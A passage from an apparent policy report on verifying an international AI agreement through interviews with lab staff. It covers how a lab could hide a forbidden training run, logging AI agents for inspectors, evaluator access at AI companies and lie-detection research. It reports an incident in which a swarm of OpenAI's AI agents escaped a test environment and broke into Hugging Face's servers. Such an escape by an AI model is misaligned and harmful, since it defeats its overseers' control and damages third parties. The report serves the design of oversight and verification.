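Selecting by job improves the odds without adding interviews. Suppose the inspectors can identify 200 staff in the likeliest jobs, and 15 of the 20 knowing employees are among them. If all 50 interviews go to those 200, the chance of a lead rises from 18% to about 54%. But a lab that learned the rule could staff its project from the other 800, and the inspectors would then find nothing. If they split the interviews evenly between the two groups, the chance is about 34% when 15 of the knowing employees are in the likeliest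 jobs, and about 12% when the lab has moved all 20 elsewhere. Splitting the interviews and keeping the exact proportions secret seems sensible.

All of this depends on an honest staff list. If the lab leaves the 20 off it, inspectors have no chance of selecting them, however many people they interview. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publication records and social media, testing whether each person knows what someone in that job should know, and comparing the number of people in each role with what is normal elsewhere. Inspectors could also ask every interviewee to name the colleagues they work with most, and look for names missing from the list. An ordinary engineer would have no reason to leave out a colleague at the next desk, but a project team working in another building under another company's name would be harder to find this way.

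### Compartmentalised work

Armies and intelligence agencies routinely divide secret work so that each person sees only one piece, and a lab could do the same. One engineer might prepare a dataset for an unspecified customer and another might speed up a piece of training code, while only five people know that the pieces belong to a forbidden run. At the invented lab, this would cut the chance that 50 interviews produce a lead from 18% to 5%.

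The other 15 people can still be useful witnesses when the work is divided. They know what they did, even if they don't know what it was for, and it may not match what the lab has declared. Baker and colleagues propose that the lab load its declarations onto a personal computer, including the training code and the record of which projects used which chips. An employee then reads the parts that concern their own work and tells the inspector whether those parts are accurate. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen, so the inspector does not learn the lab's secrets and the lab cannot see which line made the employee hesitate.

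Asking staff whether the lab's declarations match what they saw might be the most promising idea in the interview proposals, because it doesn't rely on interviewees being bad liars. Suppose that 60 people at the invented lab unknowingly worked on part of the hidden project, and that each would notice and report a mismatch with probability 0.3. Then 50 random interviews have about a 60% chance of turning up at least one mismatch. The 60 people and the 0.3 are both guesses, and some mismatches would mean nothing because honest people also misremember. A careful violator would write declarations that matched what each unwitting employee saw, but it would have to do so for all 60 and for anyone else who had noticed something.

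Compartments also create problems for the violator. Researchers who cannot discuss results with colleagues probably work more slowly, and they may become curious. People notice when a well-known engineer stops coming to meetings, so an inspector can ask who has moved desks or stopped talking about their work since the agreement took effect.

### AI agents that do the research

AI agents let a lab shrink the group without slowing the work as much. These are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing training code, launching experiments and analysing the results. Engineers already delegate a good deal to them. In an internal survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used the company's own model as a coding agent in their daily work, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model.

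Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. From then on, a violator needs only chips, rather than both experts and chips. In the table above, a secret that only two humans share has a 36% chance of coming out even if inspectors interview all 1,000 staff, and about a 2% chance if they interview only 50.

The managers and data centre builders whom Baker and colleagues expect to remain would know less about the research, but someone would still have to approve spending on electricity. As labs employ fewer researchers, inspectors should shift their interviews towards staff in cluster operations, finance and construction.

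The AI agents themselves might provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that labs keep logs, readable by inspectors, of what their AI systems did when developing new algorithms. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop, and a robust version might require new hardware. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. Baker and colleagues also suggest training all AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation. These measures work only for agents on machines that inspectors can reach, and a copy running in an unknown data centre would leave its logs there.

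### Where to meet, and who may listen

Scher and Thiergart want neutral, private meetings. These are hard to combine with Scher's suggestion that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, because the overseer would also hear the answers.

Scher's concern is still reasonable. An American inspector alone with a Chinese engineer could threaten them, probe for trade secrets, or try to recruit them as a spy. The risk is greatest when the two states inspect each other, which is also the most likely arrangement in a deal between Washington and Beijing. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used an international institution's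 inspectors about 47% of the time.

Baker and colleagues offer two ways to lower the risk without a minder. One is for a verification office to hire citizens of other countries as interviewers. The other is to limit questions to a narrow scope, so that the lab can ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors strayed from it. Asking staff would deal fairly well with attempts to collect secrets, because an engineer who resents such questions will say so. It would do less about recruitment, since an engineer who had agreed to spy would not report it. States worried about recruitment could post an official behind a glass wall to watch the meeting without hearing it. They could also make a sealed recording for an arbiter from a third country to open only if somebody complains. Interviewees might still fear that the recording would leak.

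Baker and colleagues prefer to hold interviews in a building near the lab that the inspectors physically control. They reason that encrypted messages offer no protection to an employee who is under video surveillance or has a compromised computer. They propose regular visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had stayed to talk. A trip to a neutral country offers better protection against arrest, but it takes engineers away from work for days and makes each traveller conspicuous. Short local visits are probably better for most staff, with travel available to anyone who asks for it or whom the inspectors have reason to worry about. Asylum is worth little to someone who cannot leave the country, but asking to travel may look suspicious unless some travellers are chosen at random.

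Protection also has to cover people who reveal something by accident. If an engineer lets slip that her team was on loan to another project in March, her employer may be as angry as if she had reported it deliberately. If the inspectors ask for the March records the next morning, the lab can guess who told them. The inspectors could instead finish all 50 interviews and then request records for several months at once, including months that do not interest them. The lab would then have 50 people to suspect, but it would also have more time to alter the records.

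### What staff may tell an inspector

To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would let employees give inspectors only a small amount of information. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look for more, but could not hand over models, data or code.

Narrowing the scope of interviews limits some questions less than others. Inspectors looking for a hidden training run mostly need to know who worked on what, when, and on which machines, and a lab can usually reveal those facts without giving away its methods. A lab may still object that team sizes and schedules would reveal its plans to competitors. If the violation is forbidden research, inspectors have to know what the research was about, which is nearly the same information the lab wants to keep secret. One partial solution in Scher's catalogue is to have an AI system read a lab's code and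 report only whether it contains restricted research. An interviewer could then ask who wrote a flagged piece of code and when, without asking how it works.

Existing law would not protect most of these conversations. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It does not mention foreign or international inspectors. Under the Economic Espionage Act, someone who passes on trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff who assess or manage serious safety risks when they report dangers to their superiors or to American authorities, so it does not cover most engineers or reports to foreign inspectors. Chinese law would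 probably be stricter. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that bear on national security, which officials could easily interpret to include frontier AI.

The MIRI draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent disclosure, but criminal laws against disclosure would still apply. Each state would have to pass a law that lets staff speak to the inspectors and defines the subjects they may discuss. Without such a law, lawyers would advise even truthful engineers to say as little as possible, and inspectors would find it hard to tell their caution from that of guilty colleagues.

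A reward for information can also tempt people to invent it. Baker and colleagues would pay only after inspectors independently confirm the allegation. This rule makes sense for whistleblowers, but paying ordinary interviewees for useful answers would be a mistake, because people who want to please an interviewer may exaggerate or add details.

### Inspectors' skill and pay

An inspector who cannot judge whether an engineer's account is technically plausible will miss most slips. Suppose an engineer says that a cluster spent six weeks testing a finished chatbot. An inspector who has run such tests would know whether six weeks is plausible and, if it isn't, would ask about it during the interview.

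People with that experience are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the chemical weapons agency, the OPCW, loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years' service, and that AI changes so fast that inspection procedures would need constant revision.

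An agreement would not need many such people. Twenty technical inspectors at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which governments could afford if they cared about the treaty, though such salaries would not fit the pay scales of international organisations. Each inspector could work beside an experienced interviewer who needs no AI background. Conflicts of interest may be harder to solve than pay. The most knowledgeable candidates have recently worked for a competitor and may want to return to one, so the lab would have good reason to object to them. Academics and retired engineers would draw fewer objections, but their knowledge goes out of date. A long, well-paid ban on returning to industry would help but would cost more.

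### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies now let outsiders work inside them, which shows what access labs will accept voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

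States have accepted resident inspectors before. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years under a 1987 treaty. Scher points to the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Residents would help an interview programme because they learn who sits where, which teams exist and what a normal month looks like. An inspector visiting for a week largely has to trust the staff list.

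The evaluators are in a much weaker position than a treaty inspector would have to be, because the companies chose them, can set the scope and could presumably end the arrangement. Even narrow redaction is a serious limit. When METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR at least saw that evidence. A foreign inspector might not, and the inspector's government could not judge a conclusion without reading the reasons for it.

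OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how badly staff contact with evaluators can go, even within one company. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October and cited reports that some of the sensitive information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals a week later. The company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

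The three give a different account. They accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and they wrote in a letter to its safety oversight groups that they feared communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

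OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke a written rule while doing work the company had asked them to do. Either way, an engineer deciding how much to tell an inspector would know that three people lost their jobs after a dispute about sensitive information, that one of them blamed contact with an evaluator the company had invited, and that nobody had published a clear account of which disclosures were allowed. Many people would say less as a result. If this halved the chance that an employee who knows of a violation gives something away, inspectors would need twice as many interviews to compensate.

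A treaty could reduce this fear by listing the permitted subjects in writing before the first interview and having an arbiter who does not work for the lab settle disputes about them. It could also require the lab to explain to the arbiter any dismissal within, say, a year of an interview. Labs would reasonably object that this protects people who do leak secrets, so the arbiter would need to be able to approve a dismissal quickly and in confidence. Inspectors should also ask to interview people the lab has recently dismissed, though a former employee with a grievance may have their own reasons to accuse it.

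## How well interviewers tell lies from truth unaided

Suppose an inspector interviews one of the 20 people at the invented lab who know about the hidden run, and she denies that it exists. Without records to check or specially designed questions, the inspector can judge only by what she says and how she says it. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments that put people in roughly this position. On average, participants tell lies from truth slightly better than chance, and police officers do about as well as students.

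### The typical experiment

Researchers ask volunteers to make a statement about their opinions or something they have seen or done, and tell some of them to lie. They film the statements and show them to other volunteers, known as judges, who decide whether each speaker is lying. The researchers know which speakers lied because they assigned the lies.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished documents covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 strangers make one 52-second statement apiece. The judges had no training or equipment. In most studies half the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%.

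Judges in the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of the lies (the hit rate) and 61% of the truths, so they mistook 39% of the truths for lies (the false alarm rate). Fewer than one group of judges in seven averaged more than 60%, and the best group averaged 73%. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score mostly to chance, because results vary much more among small studies than among large ones. In one study with 10,304 judgements, accuracy was 54.3%.

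Watching the speaker helped very little. Judges were right 50.5% of the time when they watched silent video, 53% when they only heard the speaker, and 54% when they did both. In direct comparisons, judges who read a transcript did about as well as judges who saw and heard the speaker. People who talked with the speaker were no better at spotting lies than observers, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. A colleague who reads the transcript would therefore probably judge the engineer's honesty about as well as the inspector who interviewed her.

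### The tendency to believe people

Judges called about 56% of statements true although only half were, a tendency researchers call truth bias. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains it with his truth-default theory, in which people presume that others are honest until something gives them a reason not to. Bond and DePaulo add that calling a statement a lie also means calling the speaker a liar, a serious accusation. They suspect that experiments understate truth bias because experimenters make judges consider whether each statement is a lie, a question that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation.

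Because judges are better at recognising truths than lies, their score depends on how many lies they hear. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of truth-default theory and concentrates on this problem, since nearly every experiment uses an even mix. If a share p of the statements are lies, and the judges' hit and false alarm rates stay the same, then:

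**share correct = 61% × (1 − p) + 47% × p**

The formula gives the familiar 54% accuracy when half of statements are lies, 61% at the invented lab, where 2% of staff would be lying, and 48% if nine statements in ten were lies. Bond and DePaulo make the same calculation for the extremes, and they warn that real judges would probably become more suspicious where they expected more lies.

The score of 61% is not necessarily an improvement, because an inspector who believed everybody at the invented lab would be right 98% of the time and catch no one. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are more informative, but an inspector can't easily improve one without worsening the other. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups of judges that caught more lies also disbelieved more true statements. The groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were and much less in how well they told lies from truth. UN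 inspectors in Iraq had strong reasons to be suspicious, and by 2003 they were doubting denials that were largely true.

### Weak cues

In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. Almost three-quarters of the cues had no connection with lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one. Gaze was among the cues with no connection, yet in a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid your gaze.

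This suggests that judges fail because they watch for the wrong things. They may instead watch for roughly the right things, which differ too little between liars and honest people to be much use. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested these two explanations against each other in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* They collected 128 documents reporting which behaviours made judges suspicious, and compared the results with DePaulo's data on how liars really behave. The table gives correlations for five of the cues. Zero means no connection, 1 or −1 means a perfect one, and a minus sign means the cue goes with honesty.

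| Cue | Connection with lying | Connection with judges' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Gives many details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Tells a plausible story | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Seems nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Looks away | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Seems competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Judges mostly lean in the right direction, but they read far too much into the cues they see. Across 57 cues, the average link with suspicion was nearly three times as strong as the average link with lying. The last row of the table is the most worrying for interviews with engineers. Judges distrusted people who seemed incompetent more than any others, but competence had almost nothing to do with lying, though only three studies, with 90 speakers between them, measured the link between competence and lying. A junior engineer who explains her work badly is likely to make a worse impression than a polished manager who is hiding something.

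Hartwig and Bond then split the judges' accuracy into three parts. One is how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the speakers' behaviour, which gave a correlation of 0.36. Another is how well such a formula can predict the judges' verdicts from the same behaviour, which gave 0.63 and reflects how consistent the judges are. The third is how closely the two formulas agree with each other, and this came out at 0.93. Multiplied together, the three give the judges' overall accuracy, also expressed as a correlation:

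**0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93**

Teaching the judges exactly which cues to use would raise the 0.93 to 1, but their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If they also became perfectly consistent, it would still reach only 0.36. The weakness of the cues limits accuracy by far the most. Hartwig and Bond had to infer the 0.93, and they say it could be between 0.73 and 0.86 if the two formulas tend to make the same mistakes. Teaching would then help more, but the weak cues would still be the main problem.

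Even these cues may look stronger than they are. Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used simulations to show that small studies, and journals' preference for positive results, could have greatly exaggerated many of the published effects. Brennen and Magnussen's *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) concludes that, with only a slight publication bias, the evidence looks the same as it would if no cue helped people spot a lie. People probably do a little better than that. Bond and DePaulo found practically the same accuracy in unpublished studies as in published ones, so publication bias is unlikely to explain why judges beat chance, though they do so by only four percentage points.

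Levine considers the number of details the best-documented cue to lying, with liars giving fewer on average. This cue would be unreliable at an AI lab, because an honest engineer whose contract and lawyers require her to protect trade secrets will also give few details, and an employee who knows of a violation can describe a real, permitted project at length.

### Knowing the right cues

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested whether people who know the research are better at telling lies from truth. They asked 246 people whether each of 17 features of a story, such as contradictions or details of place and time, is more or less common in lies. Each person then judged eight short accounts of bad experiences, four true and four invented. On average, participants were right about only five or six of the features, and many had some of them backwards. For example, 60%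 thought that liars correct themselves more often, while the research suggests that honest people do.

People who knew more about the cues rated the true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but their knowledge made no difference to how they rated the lies. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between knowledge and accuracy on true accounts was slightly weaker and could have been due to chance. Overall, they recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average just below the 50% expected from guessing. It made no difference whether they watched, listened to or read the accounts.

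Bogaard and colleagues suggest that most well-supported cues are signs of honesty, so knowing them helps people recognise a true story, while lies have less in common with one another. An inspector who knows that honest people correct themselves and tell stories out of order may therefore accuse fewer truthful engineers, but shouldn't expect to catch more liars.

### Police officers and training

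Most of the judges in these experiments were students, whereas inspectors would be professionals. Bond and DePaulo's collection included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In the 20 comparisons where professionals and other people judged the same statements, the professionals did no better. Across all the studies, professionals were right 54.5% of the time and everyone else 53.3%, and that difference shrank once Bond and DePaulo allowed for differences between the studies. Professionals were somewhat less inclined to believe people, whether those people were lying or telling the truth.

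Experience may not make interviewers better at telling lies from truth because they rarely learn whether they were right. A detective sometimes gets a confession or a court verdict, but a treaty inspector might not learn for years, if ever, whether an engineer told the truth about one month's work.

Training has improved accuracy in studies, though it is hard to know how much it would help in real interviews. Brennen and Magnussen describe a study in which eight hours of instruction on how to interpret the details of a statement took experienced American police officers from barely above chance to around 90% accuracy. The officers judged recorded audio, nobody knows how long the effect lasted, and much of the evidence for the method comes from a single laboratory. In many studies, people trained in Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of features that should be more common in accounts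 of real events, have reached a reported accuracy of around 70%. But Brennen and Magnussen cite a reanalysis which suggests that this figure describes what an ideal statistical formula could do with the checklist, and that people who use it are probably right about 58% of the time.

The checklist also shows how hard it is to catch more lies without disbelieving more true statements. Even on an optimistic estimate of its power, users who wanted to catch 95% of lies would have to disbelieve 75% of true statements. If they accepted only one false alarm per 100 true statements, they would catch fewer than nine lies in 100. Inspectors might prefer this cautious setting because it would leave them few people to follow up. But if they interviewed all 1,000 staff at the invented lab, they would on average suspect about ten honest people and fewer than two of the 20 liars.

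Brennen and Magnussen give another reason to distrust training results. During an experiment, judges learn what counts as short or vague among the statements they see, but a police officer with one suspect has no other statements to compare. This criticism applies less to a treaty inspector, who might hear 50 engineers at the same lab describe the same month. The inspector would get a sense of what a normal account sounds like, but still wouldn't know which accounts were false.

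### Higher stakes and more time

There is little evidence that fear makes liars easier to detect, although an engineer hiding a treaty violation could lose her career or her freedom, while a student lying about a film has little to lose. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to succeed, judges were slightly more accurate with the motivated ones, but in the literature as a whole their accuracy was about the same whether or not speakers had an incentive. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether they were lying or telling the truth, so an innocent engineer who fears for her job may look as guilty as one who knows about a violation.

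In the *Why Don't People Lie More* experiment, students recorded 200 videos about news events, half of them false. The students earned money for convincing viewers, and the viewers earned money for guessing correctly whether each video was true. The viewers did not do much better than chance. The students had expected them to believe 67% of the true videos and only 51% of the false ones, so they greatly overestimated how easily viewers would detect their lies. This might help inspectors. If employees who know of a violation overestimate the risk of discovery in the same way, some may decide to talk, or refuse to join the project, because they expect an interviewer to catch them, even if the interviewer could not.

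Studies of real crimes involve much higher stakes, but their results conflict. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues analysed public appeals for help, some of them made by the killers themselves. A combination of signs, including a raised eyebrow, a smile and tentative words, separated honest from deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the signs did not work when ten Brinke later tried them on new cases. A formula that fits the cases it was built on can easily fail on others, and an inspector's own theory about how engineers behave when they lie has usually not been tested on new cases at all.

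Real inspectors also have more time than 52 seconds, and this objection is stronger. In controlled comparisons, judges who had some previous exposure to a speaker scored 56%, against 52% for judges who had none. This modestly supports sending the same inspector back to the same people. Extra time also helps because it lets people check what they were told. Bond and DePaulo think the experiments leave out what matters most outside the laboratory. When people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They say that it took days, weeks or months, and that they learned the truth from physical evidence or from somebody else.

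A treaty inspector would also understand the subject, which the judges in these experiments usually had no chance to do. The research on demeanour is not evidence against the ability to spot a technically implausible account, because that is a judgement about computing. The inspector can write down the reason for it and ask a colleague to check.

In other ways the experiments probably overstate how well inspectors would do. The judges know to expect lies, which typically make up half of the statements they hear. Researchers also make everyone lie, including people who hate lying and do it badly, while a lab hiding a project could choose who joins it. Bond and DePaulo found that lies were harder to spot when speakers had time to prepare, which the invented lab's staff would have had.

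### What an inspector's impression is worth

Bond and DePaulo's averages give a rough estimate of how much an inspector can learn just from how someone comes across. Judges disbelieved 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so a lie was about 1.2 times as likely to be disbelieved as a truth (a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 39). If an inspector picks an engineer at random at the invented lab, there is a 2% chance that she knows of the hidden run and is lying about it. That chance rises to about 2.4% if the inspector finds her unconvincing and falls to about 1.7% if the inspector finds her convincing.

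Inspectors would need about 20 independent impressions of that strength, all unfavourable, to conclude that she was more likely than not lying. They couldn't collect 20 independent ones, because different observers tend to react to the same nervous manner or clumsy explanation, so two inspectors who agree that an engineer seemed shifty have learned little more than one would alone.

An inspector might reasonably use an impression that someone is lying to decide what to ask next, since a wrong impression then wastes only a few minutes. The inspector should not report it as a finding, or use it to decide who gets a second and harsher interview, without being able to point to something in the answers that another person could check.

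## Questions designed to make lies easier to spot

An inspector can't learn much from an engineer's manner, but could ask questions that honest people and liars tend to answer differently. Psychologists have been designing and testing such questions since the mid-2000s. The questions seem to help a little. Depending on which analysis is right, people who hear the answers correctly classify 55% to 71% of them as true or false, against about 54% in ordinary lie-detection experiments. Inspectors should probably use the questions anyway, because some also help honest staff remember more. The methods for scoring the answers suit AI labs less well, because researchers tested them mostly on memorable events and on people who were free to talk, whereas engineers would be describing routine work they have promised to keep secret.

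Suppose a lab has declared that it used a block of chips throughout March to test a finished chatbot, and an inspector is interviewing the engineer who kept those chips running.

### Helping honest people remember

Geiselman and colleagues developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to get fuller accounts from willing witnesses. The original version had four memory aids, according to *The effect of response modality on witness statements*. An inspector might use them like this:

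1. The inspector helps the engineer to return to the setting in her mind. "Think back to the first week of March. Where were you working? Who was on shift with you? What were you worried about?" In *Drawing to Remember*, an experiment that followed British police training, the interviewer gave such instructions slowly and paused for 10 seconds after each one.
2. The inspector asks for everything, however trivial. "Tell me all you can remember about those chips. If you can't remember something, just say so, and please don't guess."
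3. The inspector changes the order. "Start with the day the job finished and work backwards."
4. The inspector changes the point of view. "What would the person on the night shift have noticed?"

Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on how to communicate with witnesses. Several studies have found that the cognitive interview helps people recall more correct information while their accuracy stays high.

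The first step works because the surroundings of an event remind people of it. In *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026) found that witnesses recalled more when they produced their own reminders, by talking or sketching, than when the interviewer guided them. Self-produced reminders would suit a treaty inspector, who doesn't know what the engineer's office looked like in March and might plant a false detail by guessing.

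A second interview can help too. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One*, showed people a film and interviewed them about it twice. The second interview brought out new information and more errors, but the proportion of correct answers hardly changed. The gain was smallest when the interviews took place seven and nine days after the film, so a treaty inspector asking about events from nine months ago might gain even less.

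This could help staff who unknowingly worked on the hidden run remember a name or date that produces a lead, though none of it was meant to catch liars.

One later method, reality interviewing, does use the same memory aids to detect lies. The interviewer takes the person through the event five times and adds nine questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a police officer would have noticed anything wrong. The interviewer might ask the engineer, "If an inspector had walked past your desk that week, would they have seen anything unusual?" A liar who wants to keep things short should prefer "no". *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method classifies around 75% of people correctly in the available studies, but most of those studies come from one research group.

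### Making a cover story harder to keep up

Cognitive credibility assessment is a three-part questioning method that makes lying mentally harder and draws out more detail, so that true and false accounts differ more. Vrij and colleagues base it on the different strategies that liars and honest people use in interviews. Liars avoid saying anything incriminating and keep their stories simple, because an investigator could follow up on any extra detail and they may have to repeat it correctly later. Honest people are usually willing to say more, but they never report everything they know at the first attempt.

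| Component | Why it should affect liars differently | Question for the cluster engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to say more | Honest people have more to add, and liars don't want to add it | "Listen to this recording of someone describing a day out in great detail. Now tell me about March again, in that much detail." |
| Unexpected questions | Liars have prepared answers only to the questions they expected | "How did you decide which racks this job would get, and whose work had to wait?" |
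| Added mental load | Lying already takes effort, so liars have less attention to spare | "Go through the month again in reverse, starting with the last day." |

The recording in the first row is called a model statement. It works better than asking for "as many details as possible", probably because people find an example easier to follow than an instruction. Interviewers can also get people to say more by having a second interviewer nod and smile, or by asking them to draw while they talk. For example, the engineer could sketch which teams were using which racks. To add mental load, researchers have asked people to remember a car's number plate or grip an object while they answer.

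One version combines most of these techniques in five rounds. The interviewer asks for an account, plays the model statement and asks again, asks for the account in reverse order, asks for it with a sketch, and finally asks for sources an investigator could check. Researchers count what each round adds. In an initial test, honest people kept adding more than liars did.

Vrij and colleagues describe two experiments that resemble the case of an employee who describes her real duties but leaves out one job. In the first, all participants carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could have described their actions fully and truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the honest participants. In the second, the liars had to leave out one part of the mission. They also gave fewer details about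 the rest, and the evidence suggested that they did this to keep their stories simple. An employee who knows about a violation might therefore be noticeably brief even about entirely legal work.

All of these techniques require the interviewee to give an account of events. If the inspector asks, "Did you work on an undeclared training run?" and the engineer says no, there is no account for the engineer to retell backwards or draw. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* makes the same point about unexpected questions, which cannot be used on someone who simply denies having done something. Inspectors would have to start by asking what the engineer did in March, and ask the direct question later, if at all.

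The evidence for added mental load is the weakest of the three. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 studies in which 792 people answered simple questions on a computer, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Without extra load, lies took an average of 1,205 milliseconds and truths 1,019, a gap of 186. With extra load, such as a second task or a deadline, lies took 1,201 and truths 1,054, and the gap shrank to 147, mostly because honest answers slowed down. The load clearly widened the gap in two studies and clearly narrowed it in eight. Pressing keys is not the same as talking to an inspector, though, and in a separate experiment people who had to remember a number plate while giving opinions did show larger differences in speech between truths and lies. Telling a story backwards has helped in some studies of past events, but *A reverse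 order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that it did not help detect lies about people's plans.

An inspector with limited time should probably prioritize encouraging interviewees to say more, and skip asking them to remember a number plate while they talk. A tired engineer who has to recount her month in reverse order in a second language may sound evasive even if she is hiding nothing.

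### Counting details that an inspector could check

Liars know that a detailed story is more convincing, but also that an investigator might check the details. They can avoid being caught out this way by giving plenty of details that nobody can check. Researchers using the verifiability approach therefore count only the checkable ones: things the person did with somebody they name, things a named person saw, things a camera recorded, and things that left a trace, such as a phone call or a receipt.

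An inspector might ask the engineer, "Please include anything I could check, such as who you were working with, ticket numbers or messages." She might reply that a storage server failed on the 11th and stopped the job, that she and a colleague, whom she names, restarted it at about four, and that there is a ticket. That answer contains three details the inspector can check: the colleague, the ticket and the record of the restart. If she replies that it was a quiet month and she mostly kept things running, her answer contains none. But an honest engineer could easily say the same after a quiet month.

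*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), which combined 28 comparisons, found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars. The difference, *d*, was 0.49, meaning that the gap between the two groups' averages was about half the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). The paper found no evidence that liars make up for this by adding more uncheckable details. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, as employees hiding a treaty violation would.

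Asking interviewees to include checkable details seems to matter a lot. Vrij and colleagues cite another analysis, which covered 14 studies and found a difference of 0.42 overall and 0.80 when interviewers asked for such details. But Brennen and Magnussen point out that most studies of the approach were too small, that its inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet tried it in the field. They also ask how few checkable details a suspect would have to give before a scientist could tell the police that he was lying.

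Engineers who run clusters leave digital traces all day, so this approach should suit them better than people who spent the afternoon at home. But an engineer working on a hidden run leaves such traces too, and she can fill her account of that month with genuine tickets from the permitted work she also did.

### Scoring statements against a checklist

Criteria-Based Content Analysis is older than the other methods. Swedish and German psychologists began working on it in the 1950s to judge children's testimony in sexual abuse trials, where there was often no other evidence. The usual version has 19 criteria, all of them signs of honesty. Thirteen are things that liars should find hard to invent, such as details of time and place, events told out of order and unexpected complications. Most of the rest are things that liars avoid for fear of sounding suspicious, such as correcting themselves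 without being asked.

The inspector would start with an open question, such as "Tell me about the worst problem you had with that job, from beginning to end," and record the answer. A trained scorer would then mark each criterion as absent, present or frequent in the transcript and add up the marks to get a score. If the engineer said that nobody could get into the server room because the badge reader had failed, the scorer would count an unexpected complication. "No, wait, that was the Tuesday" would count as a spontaneous correction.

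Vrij and colleagues report that adults telling the truth scored higher than liars across 39 studies, with a *d* of 0.55. Age and the quality of the interview also affect the score, so experts who testify in court are supposed to adjust for them using a second checklist. Researchers found that Swedish experts using this checklist sometimes disagreed about what difference those factors made. One recommended training course for the whole procedure takes three weeks.

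A simpler checklist called Reality Monitoring covers only what people say they saw, heard, smelled, tasted or touched, and where and when. People can learn it in a few hours. Across 40 studies, the difference between honest people and liars was the same, 0.55. Inspectors with a police background may be more familiar with Scientific Content Analysis, which interprets details such as a change from "the car" to "the vehicle". Laboratory studies have found no evidence that it works.

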